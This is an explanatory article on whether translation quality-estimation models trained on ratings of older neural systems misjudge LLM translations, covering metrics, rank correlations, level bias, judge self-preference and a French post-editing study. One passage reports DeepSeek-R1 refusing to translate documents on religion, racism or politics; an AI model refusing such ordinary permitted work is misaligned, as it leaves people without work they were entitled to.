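# Do translation quality predictors trained on older neural systems misjudge translations by large language models?

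## How translations are scored without a reference

Quality estimation (QE) is the task of predicting how good a machine translation is from only the source text and the translation. The older way to score a translation is to compare it with a reference, a translation of the same text that a human has made or corrected. Texts outside a test set usually have no reference, so they can't be scored this way. Translation companies use QE scores to decide which sentences a human should correct, and developers use them to pick the best of several candidate translations.

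Most widely used QE models are neural networks that learned from human ratings of older translation systems. People now also apply them to text from large language models (LLMs), where they may not work as well. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) found that two such models tracked the quality of dedicated translation systems more closely than that of LLMs.

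### Dedicated systems and prompted LLMs

A dedicated neural machine translation system (NMT system) is an encoder-decoder network trained on a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The decoder then produces the translation piece by piece. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the source vectors and the translation so far. OPUS-MT, a family of models for single language pairs, and NLLB, Meta's model for some 200 languages, both work this way and normally translate one sentence at a time.

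To translate with an LLM, the user writes a prompt containing an instruction and the source text, and the model continues it with the translation. The prompt can hold much more than one sentence. In one set-up, Marmonier and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, up to five preceding source sentences, and in another they gave it the entire document and a set of translation guidelines. The distinction between the two kinds of system has blurred. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most participants in the 2025 translation contest of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, built their systems on LLMs, usually after training them further.

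For someone who has to score the output, the size of the input matters most directly. Take the English sentence "It was heavy." If the sentence before it was about a table, the right French is *Elle était lourde*, because *table* is feminine. An LLM with the whole document in its prompt can get this right. A scorer that receives only the one sentence and its translation has no grounds for preferring *elle* to *il*. The WMT organisers have moved towards longer units for this sort of reason, and the evaluation task of WMT26 (2026) used segments of several sentences each. (A segment is whatever unit gets its own score, often a sentence.)

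A scorer that relies on close correspondence between source and translation could mark down a correct translation for being less literal. For example, "The report was well received" can become *Le rapport a été bien reçu*, which follows the English word for word, or the equally correct but freer *Le rapport a reçu un bon accueil*. Fluency can also lead a scorer to overrate a translation, since a wrong fact or a missing clause may be harder to notice in a smooth sentence. LLMs also have some faults of their own, such as wordy output and output in the wrong language (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

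### Human ratings and reference-based scores

WMT also supplies most of the human ratings in the field, and they come in several kinds. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives the whole translation one number from 0 to 100. Most of the raters are not professionals. Because some raters are stricter than others, developers often convert the numbers to z-scores before training on them, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. DA ratings are noisy, but they cover nearly 50 language pairs.

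In multidimensional quality metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each error in the text and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighting in which a major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 point, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1, and lower is better. MQM takes far more time than DA. WMT has collected MQM ratings only since 2020 and only for a few language pairs. In 2024 it added a compromise, error span annotation (ESA), in which the rater marks errors and their severity and then sets an overall score from 0 to 100.

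Automatic scores that use a reference are much cheaper. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024) defines translation edit rate (TER) as the smallest number of edits that would turn the translation into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the budget on Friday" and the machine produced "The committee accepted the budget Friday". One substitution and one insertion repair it, so TER is 2/7, or about 0.29. A weakness of TER is that it penalizes the harmless "accepted" as much as it would a real mistranslation. TER makes more sense when the reference is a corrected version of the machine output, because it then approximates the work that a human editor had to do.

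COMET is a learned metric: a neural network that predicts the rating a human would give. The version in general use, COMET-22, computes one vector each for the source, the translation and the reference, and derives from them a score that normally falls between 0 and 1. (The name is slightly ambiguous. The contest entry that Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) describe in *COMET-22* combined two models, whereas the default download is a single model that learned from DA.)

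Researchers test a QE model by comparing its output with another measure of quality, called the criterion score. Ideally this comes from human ratings, but often it is TER or COMET, computed with a reference that the QE model did not receive. The choice of criterion matters a good deal because the criterion can have faults of its own.

### How a learned QE model works

The first COMET models needed a reference, but later ones did not, as *LocQE* (2026) summarises. CometKiwi, from 2022, became the best known of these. It takes only the source and the translation as input, as the example code for Unbabel's *WMT22 COMETKiwi DA* shows.

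The model in *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the source and its translation into one sequence and passes it through an encoder. The encoder is built on InfoXLM, a 24-layer network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. A pretrained network that others build on is called a base model. In each layer, the vector for a word in the translation can draw on every word in the source, so a missing or mistranslated word can affect the vectors. The model then takes a weighted average of the layers and keeps only the vector at the first position to represent the whole pair. A small two-layer network, the regression layer, turns this vector into the predicted score.

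Before training, that number means nothing. Training presents the model with translations that humans have already rated and computes a loss for each:

L = ½ (y − ŷ)²

Here y is the human rating and ŷ is the model's output. If the raters gave 0.80 and the model outputs 0.60, the loss is 0.02. An output of 0.40 doubles the error and quadruples the loss, to 0.08. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the average loss. CometKiwi was first trained this way on 657,000 rated translations in 24 language pairs from WMT 2017 to 2019. At that stage the input also included the references, as extra training material. Its developers then continued training on other rated data, mainly the MLQE-PE corpus, with only the source and translation as input.

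For translations the model cannot distinguish, a squared loss is smallest when the output equals their average human rating, so the model's scores depend on which ratings were in the training set. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested this by retraining COMET on altered data. When they removed the worst-rated quarter of the English–German translations from the training data, the average score on an unchanged English–German test set rose from 0.770 to 0.790. When they removed the best-rated quarter of the English–Chinese translations, the average on an unchanged English–Chinese test set fell from 0.770 to 0.751.

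Inputs unlike anything in the training data can get odd scores. In the same study, CometKiwi gave empty translations from German into English an average of 0.54, against 0.79 for the output of a real system, presumably because no rater had ever scored an empty translation. Google's MetricX developers found similar gaps and filled some of them with artificial bad examples. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) report in *MetricX-24* that the previous version ranked an intact translation above a truncated one in only 58% of test pairs. The new version, trained with artificial examples and other changes, did so in 96%. This suggests that such faults can be fixed, though the developers had to know of the fault before they could write examples of it.

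### Which translations the evaluators learned from

The same few evaluators recur in the debate about LLM translations. Two of them are MetricX-24 and its successor, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) present in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. Both follow the same principle as CometKiwi but use much larger base models, and the same model can score translations with or without a reference.

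*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three Sentinel metrics, each deliberately given only the source, only the translation or only the reference. Researchers use them to check the tests used to evaluate metrics, because a metric that never compares source and translation should do badly.

GEMBA is an LLM judge, meaning a general-purpose LLM prompted to score translations. The original version uses a single prompt, with or without a reference, according to the survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024). The table lists the version entered in WMT in 2025.

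| Evaluator | Base model | Human ratings in training | Reference | LLM translations among those rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | InfoXLM | WMT 2017–2019, MLQE-PE | No | None |
| COMET-22 | XLM-R | WMT 2017–2019, MLQE-PE | Yes | None |
| MetricX-24 | mT5-XXL | DA 2015–2022, MQM 2021–2022 | Optional | Probably none |
| MetricX-25 | Gemma 3 12B | DA 2015–2023, MQM 2020–2023 | Optional | Some, from 2023 |
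| Sentinel (source-only, translation-only) | XLM-R | WMT 2017–2022 | No | Probably none |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini | None | No | Does not apply |

The argument depends on the last column, which therefore needs some support. The WMT ratings cover the systems that took part in each year's translation contest. From 2017 to 2019 those were dedicated translation systems, most of them neural. GPT-3, which made prompting a common technique, appeared only in 2020. MLQE-PE adds more output from NMT systems. The case is therefore clear for CometKiwi-22 and COMET-22.

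The evidence for ratings up to 2022 is less direct, but the titles of WMT's yearly reports are a reasonable guide. In the bibliography of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the 2022 report's title doesn't mention LLMs, and the 2023 title includes the remark that they "are here but not quite there yet". Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) stated in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the LLM era had begun but translation was still unsolved. By then, MQM raters were scoring GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro alongside commercial translation services.

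Only the last of MetricX-25's nine years of DA ratings comes from the period when LLMs took part. But its developers used the 2024 ratings to choose among saved versions of the model, so LLM translations also influenced the model somewhat through that choice. Its base model, Gemma 3, dates from 2025, and its pretraining data may well include LLM-written text. Many entrants in 2015, when the MetricX data begin, were still statistical systems that assembled translations from stored phrases, so the usual description of these evaluators as products of older *neural* systems is slightly oversimplified.

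People still use the 2022 models despite these problems. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), for instance, evaluates a pipeline in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates shop texts into six languages and other LLMs correct them, and it reports both COMET-22 and CometKiwi scores. These scores aren't independent, because both models learned from the same ratings, and a blind spot that comes from those ratings would probably affect both.

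### Kendall's τ, segments and systems

Much of the evidence takes the form of a rank correlation, usually Kendall's τ (tau). It compares two scores by asking, for every pair of items, whether both scores put the same item ahead. Pairs on which they agree are concordant, the others discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The result runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Here are four segments with made-up scores:

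| Segment | QE score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 95 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 70 |

Four segments make six pairs. The two scores agree on 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4. They disagree on 1–2, where the raters preferred segment 2, and on 3–4, where they preferred segment 4. So τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Without ties, the share of pairs in agreement is (1 + τ)/2, here two thirds, which is often easier to interpret than τ. A fall in τ from 0.50 to 0.40 means that the scores agree on 70 pairs in 100 instead of 75. Marmonier and colleagues use a variant, τ-b, that corrects for ties. When the criterion is TER or MQM, where lower is better, one has to reverse the sign before interpreting the result.

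Because τ measures only rank agreement, subtracting 0.20 from every QE score in the table leaves it at 0.33. When computed for one translation system at a time, τ therefore cannot detect a level bias, which is a tendency to score one kind of system too high or too low compared with another of the same true quality.

A level bias shows up at the system level, where each system's scores are averaged over a whole test set and the averages are compared. Suppose human raters give system X an average of 0.85 and system Y 0.80. A QE model that orders each system's segments perfectly, but takes 0.10 off every score for X, has a τ of 1 for both systems and still ranks Y above X. Conversely, a model with many random errors on single segments may rank systems correctly, because the errors cancel in the average. WMT therefore reports both levels. In the 2026 procedure, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) follows,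 the segment-level measure checks whether differences between scores match differences between human ratings. The system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the order of pairs of systems and accounts for how certain that order is.

"Segment level" can refer to two different comparisons. Marmonier and colleagues took one system at a time and correlated scores across all its segments. The main segment-level measure at WMT25 instead compared different systems' translations of the same source. The Sentinel metric uses only the source, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score and cannot rank them. But it can still reach a respectable τ across a single system's segments, because hard sentences tend to get worse translations.

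## Theory: how a predictor could come to favour one kind of system

Marmonier and colleagues found that two QE models ranked sentences from NMT systems more accurately than sentences from LLMs. This does not show that QE models give NMT output higher scores than it deserves, because a predictor can rank LLM output less accurately without overscoring NMT output, and vice versa.

### Level bias and rank agreement

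Suppose an NMT system and an LLM each translate four sentences, and human raters give both systems the same four ratings. Predictor A takes 0.10 off the score of every LLM translation. Predictor B has no such penalty but mixes up LLM translations of similar quality.

| Human rating | A, NMT | A, LLM | B, NMT | B, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
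| 80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Kendall's τ** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

A has only a level bias, and B has only poor rank agreement on the LLM's output. These faults affect different users. Someone who uses A to choose between an LLM translation that deserves a score of 85 and an NMT translation that deserves 80 will choose the worse one. If someone uses B to find the LLM's weakest sentences, they will often send the wrong ones for correction.

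A lower τ for LLMs is therefore not evidence that the predictor scores their translations too low. The predictor may not even be less accurate on them, since a correlation also falls when the translations differ little in quality (range restriction).

Level bias needs its own measure. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, estimate a curve f_k for each system k, which gives the average human rating that goes with each metric score. They estimate another curve, f_G, from all systems pooled. If the metric treats systems alike, the curves coincide. The expected deviation of a system is

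ED(k) = average of f_G(m) − average of f_k(m)

taken over the metric scores m of its translations. The second average is simply the system's mean human rating, so a positive value means that the metric overrates the system. On Chinese–English translations from WMT 2023, they applied this to XCOMET, a learned metric that also marks errors. An XCOMET score of 0.7 went with an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system but −10.2 for NLLB (0 is perfect). NLLB had an expected deviation of +2.0 and GPT-4 one of −0.5.

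This apparent bias against LLMs could also be plain inaccuracy, because the measure picks up both. A metric that output random numbers would have a flat pooled curve, so it would underrate the best system and overrate the worst. The gap between its highest and lowest expected deviations would equal the gap between the best and worst human averages, which was 10.5 points for English–German. On that data, von Däniken and colleagues measured a deviation gap of 11.2 for Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under an NMT model, and 3.8 for CometKiwi. The large gap for Prism-src could therefore come from bias or just from poor accuracy on this task.

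Comparing GPT-4 with a system of similar quality is fairer. On English–German, XCOMET underrated GPT-4 by 1.04 points and an online translation service with nearly the same average human score by 0.87. On Hebrew–English, it underrated GPT-4 by 0.36 and a comparable service by 0.44. There is little sign in these figures of a penalty for LLMs as such. The evidence for a level bias towards NLLB is stronger, since on English–German XCOMET overrated NLLB by 1.14 but underrated a competing system with a slightly higher average human score by 0.13.

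Research on LLM judges has run into the same problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. They first measured how much more support each judge gave its own family's answers than other families' answers. Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004), mainly because Qwen's answers were better. They then held the answers fixed and measured how much more support each family's answers got from their own family's judge than from the other judges. On that measure, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076.

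The same comparison can be made with the WMT data. XCOMET and GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that runs on GPT-4, both underrated the English–German online service by 0.87. But XCOMET underrated GPT-4 by 1.04, while GEMBA-MQM underrated it by only 0.40. This could mean that GEMBA-MQM favours its own model or that XCOMET scores GPT-4 too low. The comparison shows only how the two evaluators differ, so it would not reveal a bias they share.

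With enough human ratings, researchers can hold quality fixed directly by comparing translations that humans rated equally. *Penalizing Length* (2025) groups translations with the same human-rated quality but different lengths and checks whether CometKiwi and MetricX-24 score them differently. Similar groups that mix NMT and LLM translations would give a clean test of whether a predictor favours one kind of system.

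### Unfamiliar training data

A QE model learns which features of a translation were associated with low ratings in its training data, and these associations may not hold for another kind of system. Suppose that smooth translations by older NMT systems averaged 85 and clumsy ones 60, because clumsy wording and wrong meaning tended to occur together. A predictor that relied only on smoothness would give every smooth translation about 85. If an LLM's translations are all smooth but raters give them 78 on average, the predictor would overrate them by about 7 points. It also couldn't rank them, because it would give them all about the same score.

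The level bias could equally go the other way if free wording was often a sign of error in the training data. This mechanism therefore predicts lower rank agreement on LLM output, but not the direction of any level bias.

The closest experiment varied the subject matter instead of the translation system. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, collected about 25,000 MQM ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. Because τ depends partly on the quality of the translations in a test set, they did not compare it directly between biomedical and WMT texts. Instead, they measured each metric's lead over simple metrics such as TER, which have no training data. COMET and other metrics trained on WMT ratings had a much smaller lead on the biomedical texts. BERTScore and Prism, which use a pretrained network but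 learn from no human ratings, showed no such drop. Prompted LLM judges such as GEMBA also showed a large drop, but their LLMs' training data is not public, so the cause is unclear.

Follow-up experiments suggest that COMET was weaker on biomedical texts because of the ratings it was trained on. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to its training data raised τ on the biomedical test set from 0.287 to 0.313, and with 6,000 it reached 0.328. Further training of the base model on biomedical text helped BERTScore, which compares word vectors from the same base model, but did not help COMET. COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts in absolute terms.

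If training data explains why predictors judge NMT systems and LLMs differently, adding rated LLM translations to that data should shrink the difference. Every predictor trained on the old ratings should also show the difference, whatever its base model. It would count against this explanation if the difference remained after retraining on plenty of rated LLM translations, or if an evaluator trained without ratings showed it just as strongly on translations with the same spread of quality.

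One failed retraining would not refute it, though, because some faults are evidently hard to learn even from suitable examples. The artificial examples that Juraska and colleagues added for MetricX-24 helped with most faults, but accuracy on missing punctuation stayed between 82% and 86% with or without them.

### A base model shared with the criterion

Two scores that make the same mistakes will agree more than their accuracy justifies. Write the predictor's score as P = q + s + a and the criterion score as C = q + s + b. Here q is the true quality, s an error that both share, and a and b are their separate errors. If these four parts are independent and a and b have the same variance, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two scores is

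r = (Var q + Var s) / (Var q + Var s + Var a)

Suppose Var q is 1 and the two errors in each score have a combined variance of 1. With no shared error, r is 0.50. If half of the error variance is shared, r rises to 0.75, although the predictor is as accurate as before.

Marmonier and colleagues raise this problem for CometKiwi and COMET-22, which have closely related base models and overlapping training data. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that most translation metrics have similar architectures and training data, so they may correlate more than their agreement with human raters would explain. In their data, COMET and BLEURT, another learned metric, correlated at 0.75 on single translations. They conclude that if developers have tuned a system to one metric, a related metric is a poor check on that system.

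Inflation could be equally large for NMT systems and LLMs. It would be larger for NMT systems only if the two scores shared more of their errors on NMT output. If the total error variance stays at 1 and the shared part is 0.5 for NMT translations and 0.3 for LLM translations, r is 0.75 for the NMT system and 0.65 for the LLM, even though the predictor is equally accurate on both. This might happen if both scoring models learned the same shortcuts from ratings of NMT output, and those shortcuts apply less often to LLM output.

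If shared errors explain the difference, it should disappear, or at least shrink considerably, when human ratings or TER replace COMET as the criterion. If it remains just as large against independent human ratings, shared errors cannot be the reason. MetricX-24 offers a partial check because its base model, mT5, is unrelated to COMET's. But it was trained on many of the same ratings, so it could still share errors with COMET.

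### The scorer's own likelihood

Any model that generates text also assigns probabilities to text it did not generate, so it can be used as a scorer. Prism-src scores a translation by the average log-probability that a multilingual NMT model assigns to its words, given the source. It uses no human ratings. Such a scorer gives high scores to the kind of text it would generate, which plausibly benefits similar generators.

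Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, extend this argument to every metric that works without a reference. A translation system, as they describe it, consists of a function θ(x, y) that scores each possible translation y of a source x, and a search for the translation with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax_y θ(x, y)

A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same two inputs. Combined with a search for the translation that maximises M, it is therefore a translation system. This does not work for a reference-based metric, because it also needs the reference, which a system does not have when it translates.

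They draw three conclusions from this. The system implicit in the metric gets the best possible score by definition, so a developer can raise the score just by searching better for high-scoring translations. Systems that resemble the implicit one get higher scores than they should. A translation that is better than the implicit system's output loses points for being different, even if a human wrote it.

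They tested this on WMT data from 2019. Translations chosen to maximise Prism-src had higher Prism-src scores than every contestant, but BLEURT rated them as only average. One German source sentence says that a man isn't ill but has *einen mächtigen Kater*, a massive hangover. *Kater* also means "tomcat", and the translation that maximised Prism-src said he had a powerful cat. It scored higher (−0.4) than the correct human translation (−1.6). Across the German–English data, all contestants but one had a better Prism-src score than the human reference.

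Deutsch and colleagues also tested COMET-QE, a forerunner of CometKiwi trained on human ratings. They took candidate translations from a strong NMT system and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. For German–English, the chosen translations averaged 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best contest entry. COMET-QE underrated human translations less than Prism-src did. Deutsch and colleagues suggest this is because its training data included ratings of some human translations.

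Finally, they used the maximising translations as substitute references and measured how close each system's output came to them. This closeness correlated strongly with the metric's own score, averaging 0.95 across language pairs for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. They take this as evidence that each metric rewards similarity to its own implicit system.

The formal part of the argument also covers regression models such as CometKiwi, since CometKiwi is a function of source and translation that can be maximised. But the argument implies a bias towards NMT systems only if the highest-scoring text resembles NMT output. Prism-src meets this condition by construction, because its scoring model is an NMT system. CometKiwi instead predicts a human rating and never computes the probability of a translation. If its training had worked perfectly, the highest-scoring text would be the one that human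 raters like best, and resembling that text would be a merit.

The correlation of 0.92 does not establish the missing premise, because good systems tend to be closer to any good translation, and even a perfectly fair metric could show a high correlation. The substitute references for COMET-QE also came from an NMT system's list of candidates, so they would have resembled NMT output whichever metric had chosen them.

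Even for likelihood scorers, the practical harm is uncertain. Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, built larger versions of Prism-src and measured how much each system's output overlapped with the scorer's own translations. If similarity brought an unfair advantage, the scorer should have ranked the most similar system higher than human raters did, and the least similar one lower. They found errors in both directions and no clear pattern. Their scorer was a middling translator, but it was still fairly good at ranking systems that translated better than it did. This is possible because a scorer can order two translations correctly even if it would have produced neither.

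Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists and that Agrawal and colleagues only found no damage to the rankings. That is a fair reading, but it concedes that no such damage was found, which is much of what matters in practice. Agrawal and colleagues add that their multilingual scorer was unusually different from most of the systems it scored, so a scorer more closely related to those systems might do worse.

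Likelihood could still affect CometKiwi's scores indirectly. Its base model learned to fill in hidden words before any training on ratings, so its vectors probably contain some information about how predictable the wording is. If predictable wording tended to receive high ratings in the training data, the regression layer could use that information. The effect would then come from the training ratings, not from a built-in preference for the output of similar generators.

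The likelihood route is more plausible for LLM judges, which themselves generate text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compares LLM and human verdicts on pairs of answers. The LLM verdicts depended more on perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model) than the human verdicts did, even for answers the judge had not written. In summarisation, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) reports that scorers built on the models BART and T5 gave higher scores to summaries from their own base model.

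Likelihood does not seem to be the whole explanation. The judges that Awuni and colleagues tested assigned about twice the probability per word piece to answers from their own family as to other answers, but controlling for this removed only 61% of the family effect. When *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares only the outputs most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio (1 means no preference) is still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though just 1.03 on a health benchmark. Part of the measured self-preference may also come from weak judges, since Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that only 51% of earlier examples remained statistically significant after controlling for judge quality.

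For translation, the likelihood route predicts a level bias whose direction depends on the scorer. An NMT-based scorer should overrate NMT systems, and an LLM judge should overrate LLMs, especially those in its own family. One could refute this explanation for a given evaluator by showing that, among translations with equal human ratings, its score does not rise with the probability under its base model. The likelihood route does not obviously predict the lower τ that Marmonier and colleagues found within each LLM's output.

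### Is the effect architectural?

Marmonier and colleagues describe their result as "an architectural effect, not simply a matter of context size". They base this on Llama 4 Scout's results with a short context, which were closer to its whole-document results than to the NMT systems' results. This is reasonable evidence against context size as the cause, but it doesn't isolate architecture, because the LLMs also differed from the NMT systems in training data and size. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, and the largest NMT model has 3.3 billion.

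Strictly speaking, an architecture is the layout of a network. The NMT systems in the study are encoder-decoders, while LLMs such as Llama normally have only a decoder. CometKiwi is an encoder with a regression layer, so it matches neither. MetricX-24 has an encoder and a decoder because it is based on mT5, which has both.

MetricX-25 has the layout of an encoder, like CometKiwi, but its weights come from an LLM. Juraska and colleagues loaded the weights of Gemma 3's decoder into an encoder, averaged the resulting vectors and added a regression layer. They trained it mostly on ratings of older translation systems. The table shows which kind of translation each evaluator should handle better, or overrate, if only one of these properties mattered.

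| If this property matters | CometKiwi-22 | MetricX-24 | MetricX-25 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (same layout) | Neither | NMT | Neither | LLM |
| Training data (rated translations) | NMT | NMT | NMT, perhaps less strongly | Neither |
| Model lineage (same pretrained family) | Neither | Neither | LLM, especially Gemma | LLM, especially GPT |

Both QE models in the study, CometKiwi and MetricX-24, tracked the quality of NMT output more closely than that of LLM output. Of the explanations in the table, only training data predicts this for both models. Architecture could explain the result for MetricX-24, but the CometKiwi result would need another cause. A training-data effect is therefore the better guess, unless the difference comes from range restriction.

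Newer evaluators would allow sharper tests. MetricX-25 has a completely different base model from MetricX-24 but was trained on only slightly different ratings. Juraska and colleagues report that the share of Japanese–Chinese translation pairs ordered correctly without a reference rose from 53.0% to 56.7%, but they pooled all kinds of systems. Separate figures for NMT and LLM translations would show whether the base model's lineage matters. The same team also built GemSpanEval, which keeps Gemma 3's decoder and lists errors as text. Comparing it with MetricX-25 would nearly isolate the effect of architecture, although GemSpanEval is more than twice as large and was trained only on MQM annotations.

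## The post-editing study that compared nine translations of each sentence

The study that found QE models more accurate on NMT output grew out of a project to translate some 6,000 English Wikipedia sentences into French. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) describes the project, which was meant to let future translators into Occitan, Picard and other regional languages of France work from French. The researchers estimated that a professional translation would have cost around €50,000. They instead generated nine machine translations of every sentence, picked one and corrected it by hand. Marmonier and colleagues then reused all nine for their QE study, which they presented at the LREC conference in May 2026.

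### How the study worked

The source text is the OLDI Seed Corpus, which has 6,193 English segments on subjects from cartography to Gothic architecture. The segments average 22 words. Four of the nine translations come from NMT systems that worked sentence by sentence: OPUS-MT, the multilingual model MADLAD-400-3B, and NLLB in two sizes, with 3.3 billion and 600 million parameters. The other five come from only two LLMs. Llama 4 Scout produced four of them, each from a different prompt:

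- a single segment, with translation guidelines and up to five earlier segments as context
- the whole document, with the guidelines
- the whole document, without the guidelines
- the whole document, with the guidelines and the French Wikipedia article on the same subject

DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that reasons before it answers, produced the fifth from whole documents with the guidelines.

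Two of the authors, both native French speakers, did the editing. For each segment, they saw all nine candidates, listed from highest to lowest CometKiwi score, with each system's name and score. They chose the most promising candidate, improved its wording and checked technical terms in outside sources. The study used this edited translation as the only reference for each segment.

Because DeepSeek-R1 refused to translate a few documents on religion, racism or politics, Marmonier and colleagues excluded 165 segments from the correlations for every system, leaving 6,028. They scored all the translations with CometKiwi-22 and with MetricX-24 in its reference-free mode. Then, separately for each set of translations, they computed Kendall's τ between these scores and two criterion scores, COMET-22 and TER, which both used the post-edited reference. They also tried chrF, which measures overlap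 in short character sequences, and the results were much the same as with TER. The only human judgment in the data is the post-editing, as there are no human ratings of the nine candidates.

### How large is the difference?

With COMET as the criterion, CometKiwi's τ averaged 0.49 for the NMT systems and 0.43 for the LLMs. This means that CometKiwi and COMET rank two segments translated by the same system in the same order about 74.5% of the time for NMT systems and 71.5% for LLMs. Individual systems differed more than these averages. OPUS-MT, one of the weakest, had a τ of 0.53, and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, had 0.33.

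MetricX-24 and TER have much less in common than CometKiwi and COMET do, and their τ averaged only 0.20 for NMT systems and 0.15 for LLMs. Someone who used MetricX-24 to guess which of two translations needs more editing would be right about 60% of the time for an NMT system and 57.5% for an LLM, compared with 50% by chance. For that purpose, the low accuracy on both kinds of system is a bigger problem than the difference between them.

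The group averages also depend heavily on DeepSeek-R1. From the published figures, the average for the four Llama runs must be about

(5 × 0.43 − 0.33) / 4 = 0.455

Without DeepSeek-R1, the gap between NMT systems and LLMs is therefore about 0.035 instead of 0.06. If one also leaves out OPUS-MT, at the other extreme, the remaining three NMT systems average about 0.477, and the gap shrinks to roughly 0.02. (The published figures are rounded, so this last estimate could be off by about 0.015 either way.)

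Counting each LLM only once is also defensible, because the four Llama runs are far from independent. The document-level runs with and without guidelines produced identical translations for more than 76% of the segments. Giving Llama and DeepSeek-R1 equal weight lowers the LLM average to 0.39 and widens the gap to 0.10. The gap therefore ranges from about 0.02 to 0.10, depending on how one treats two systems at opposite ends of the quality range.

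Marmonier and colleagues found the difference statistically significant in a bootstrap test. The test draws segments at random, some of them more than once, recomputes the correlations, and repeats this many times. If the NMT average is higher in nearly every draw, the difference probably doesn't depend on which sentences were in the corpus. The result is convincing because, with 6,028 segments, the sampling error of a single τ is below 0.01.

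But the six models stay the same in every draw, so the test can't show whether the result holds for other NMT systems or LLMs. Even if both LLMs had a lower τ than all four NMT systems, the result would not pass the usual 5% threshold, because it would occur in 1 out of 15 cases if the kind of system made no difference. The real evidence is somewhat weaker still, since two of the NMT systems belong to the same family. The bootstrap therefore supports a claim about these six models, but a claim about LLMs in general would require testing more LLMs.

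### How the QE models ranked the nine systems

Computing τ for one system at a time cannot reveal a level bias. The project also published each system's average rank by CometKiwi score and its average MetricX-24 score, which provide some evidence on whether there is one. MetricX-24 predicts an error score, so lower is better in every column of this table except COMET.

| System | TER | COMET | Average CometKiwi rank | MetricX-24 |
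|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.4 | 0.922 | 4.27 | 2.22 |
| Llama, segment | 26.1 | 0.898 | 4.35 | 2.25 |
| MADLAD-400-3B | 26.7 | 0.896 | 4.13 | 2.24 |
| Llama, document, no guidelines | 26.7 | 0.895 | 4.12 | 2.32 |
| Llama, document | 26.7 | 0.895 | 4.18 | 2.33 |
| Llama, document and Wikipedia | 27.3 | 0.892 | 4.44 | 2.45 |
| NLLB-3.3B | 27.7 | 0.893 | 4.12 | 2.23 |
| OPUS-MT | 31.8 | 0.873 | 5.47 | 2.71 |
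| NLLB-600M | 32.8 | 0.878 | 5.24 | 2.55 |

DeepSeek-R1 is far ahead on TER and COMET but fifth by average CometKiwi rank. NLLB-3.3B ties for the best average CometKiwi rank, although its TER and COMET scores are unremarkable. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that CometKiwi's ranking does not match the quality the editors perceived, and that they often overrode it.

Part of this mismatch seems to be an artefact of the refusals. Unlike the other columns, the rank column appears to cover all 6,193 segments, because the published percentages (such as 1,457 first places, or 23.53%, for DeepSeek-R1) only work out with that total. If DeepSeek-R1's entry was empty for the 165 segments it refused, it almost certainly came last there. Zouhar and colleagues found that only 2 of 2,075 English–Chinese translations got a lower CometKiwi score than an empty line. If DeepSeek-R1 was ninth on all 165 segments,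 its average rank on the rest is

(6,193 × 4.27 − 165 × 9) / 6,028 ≈ 4.14

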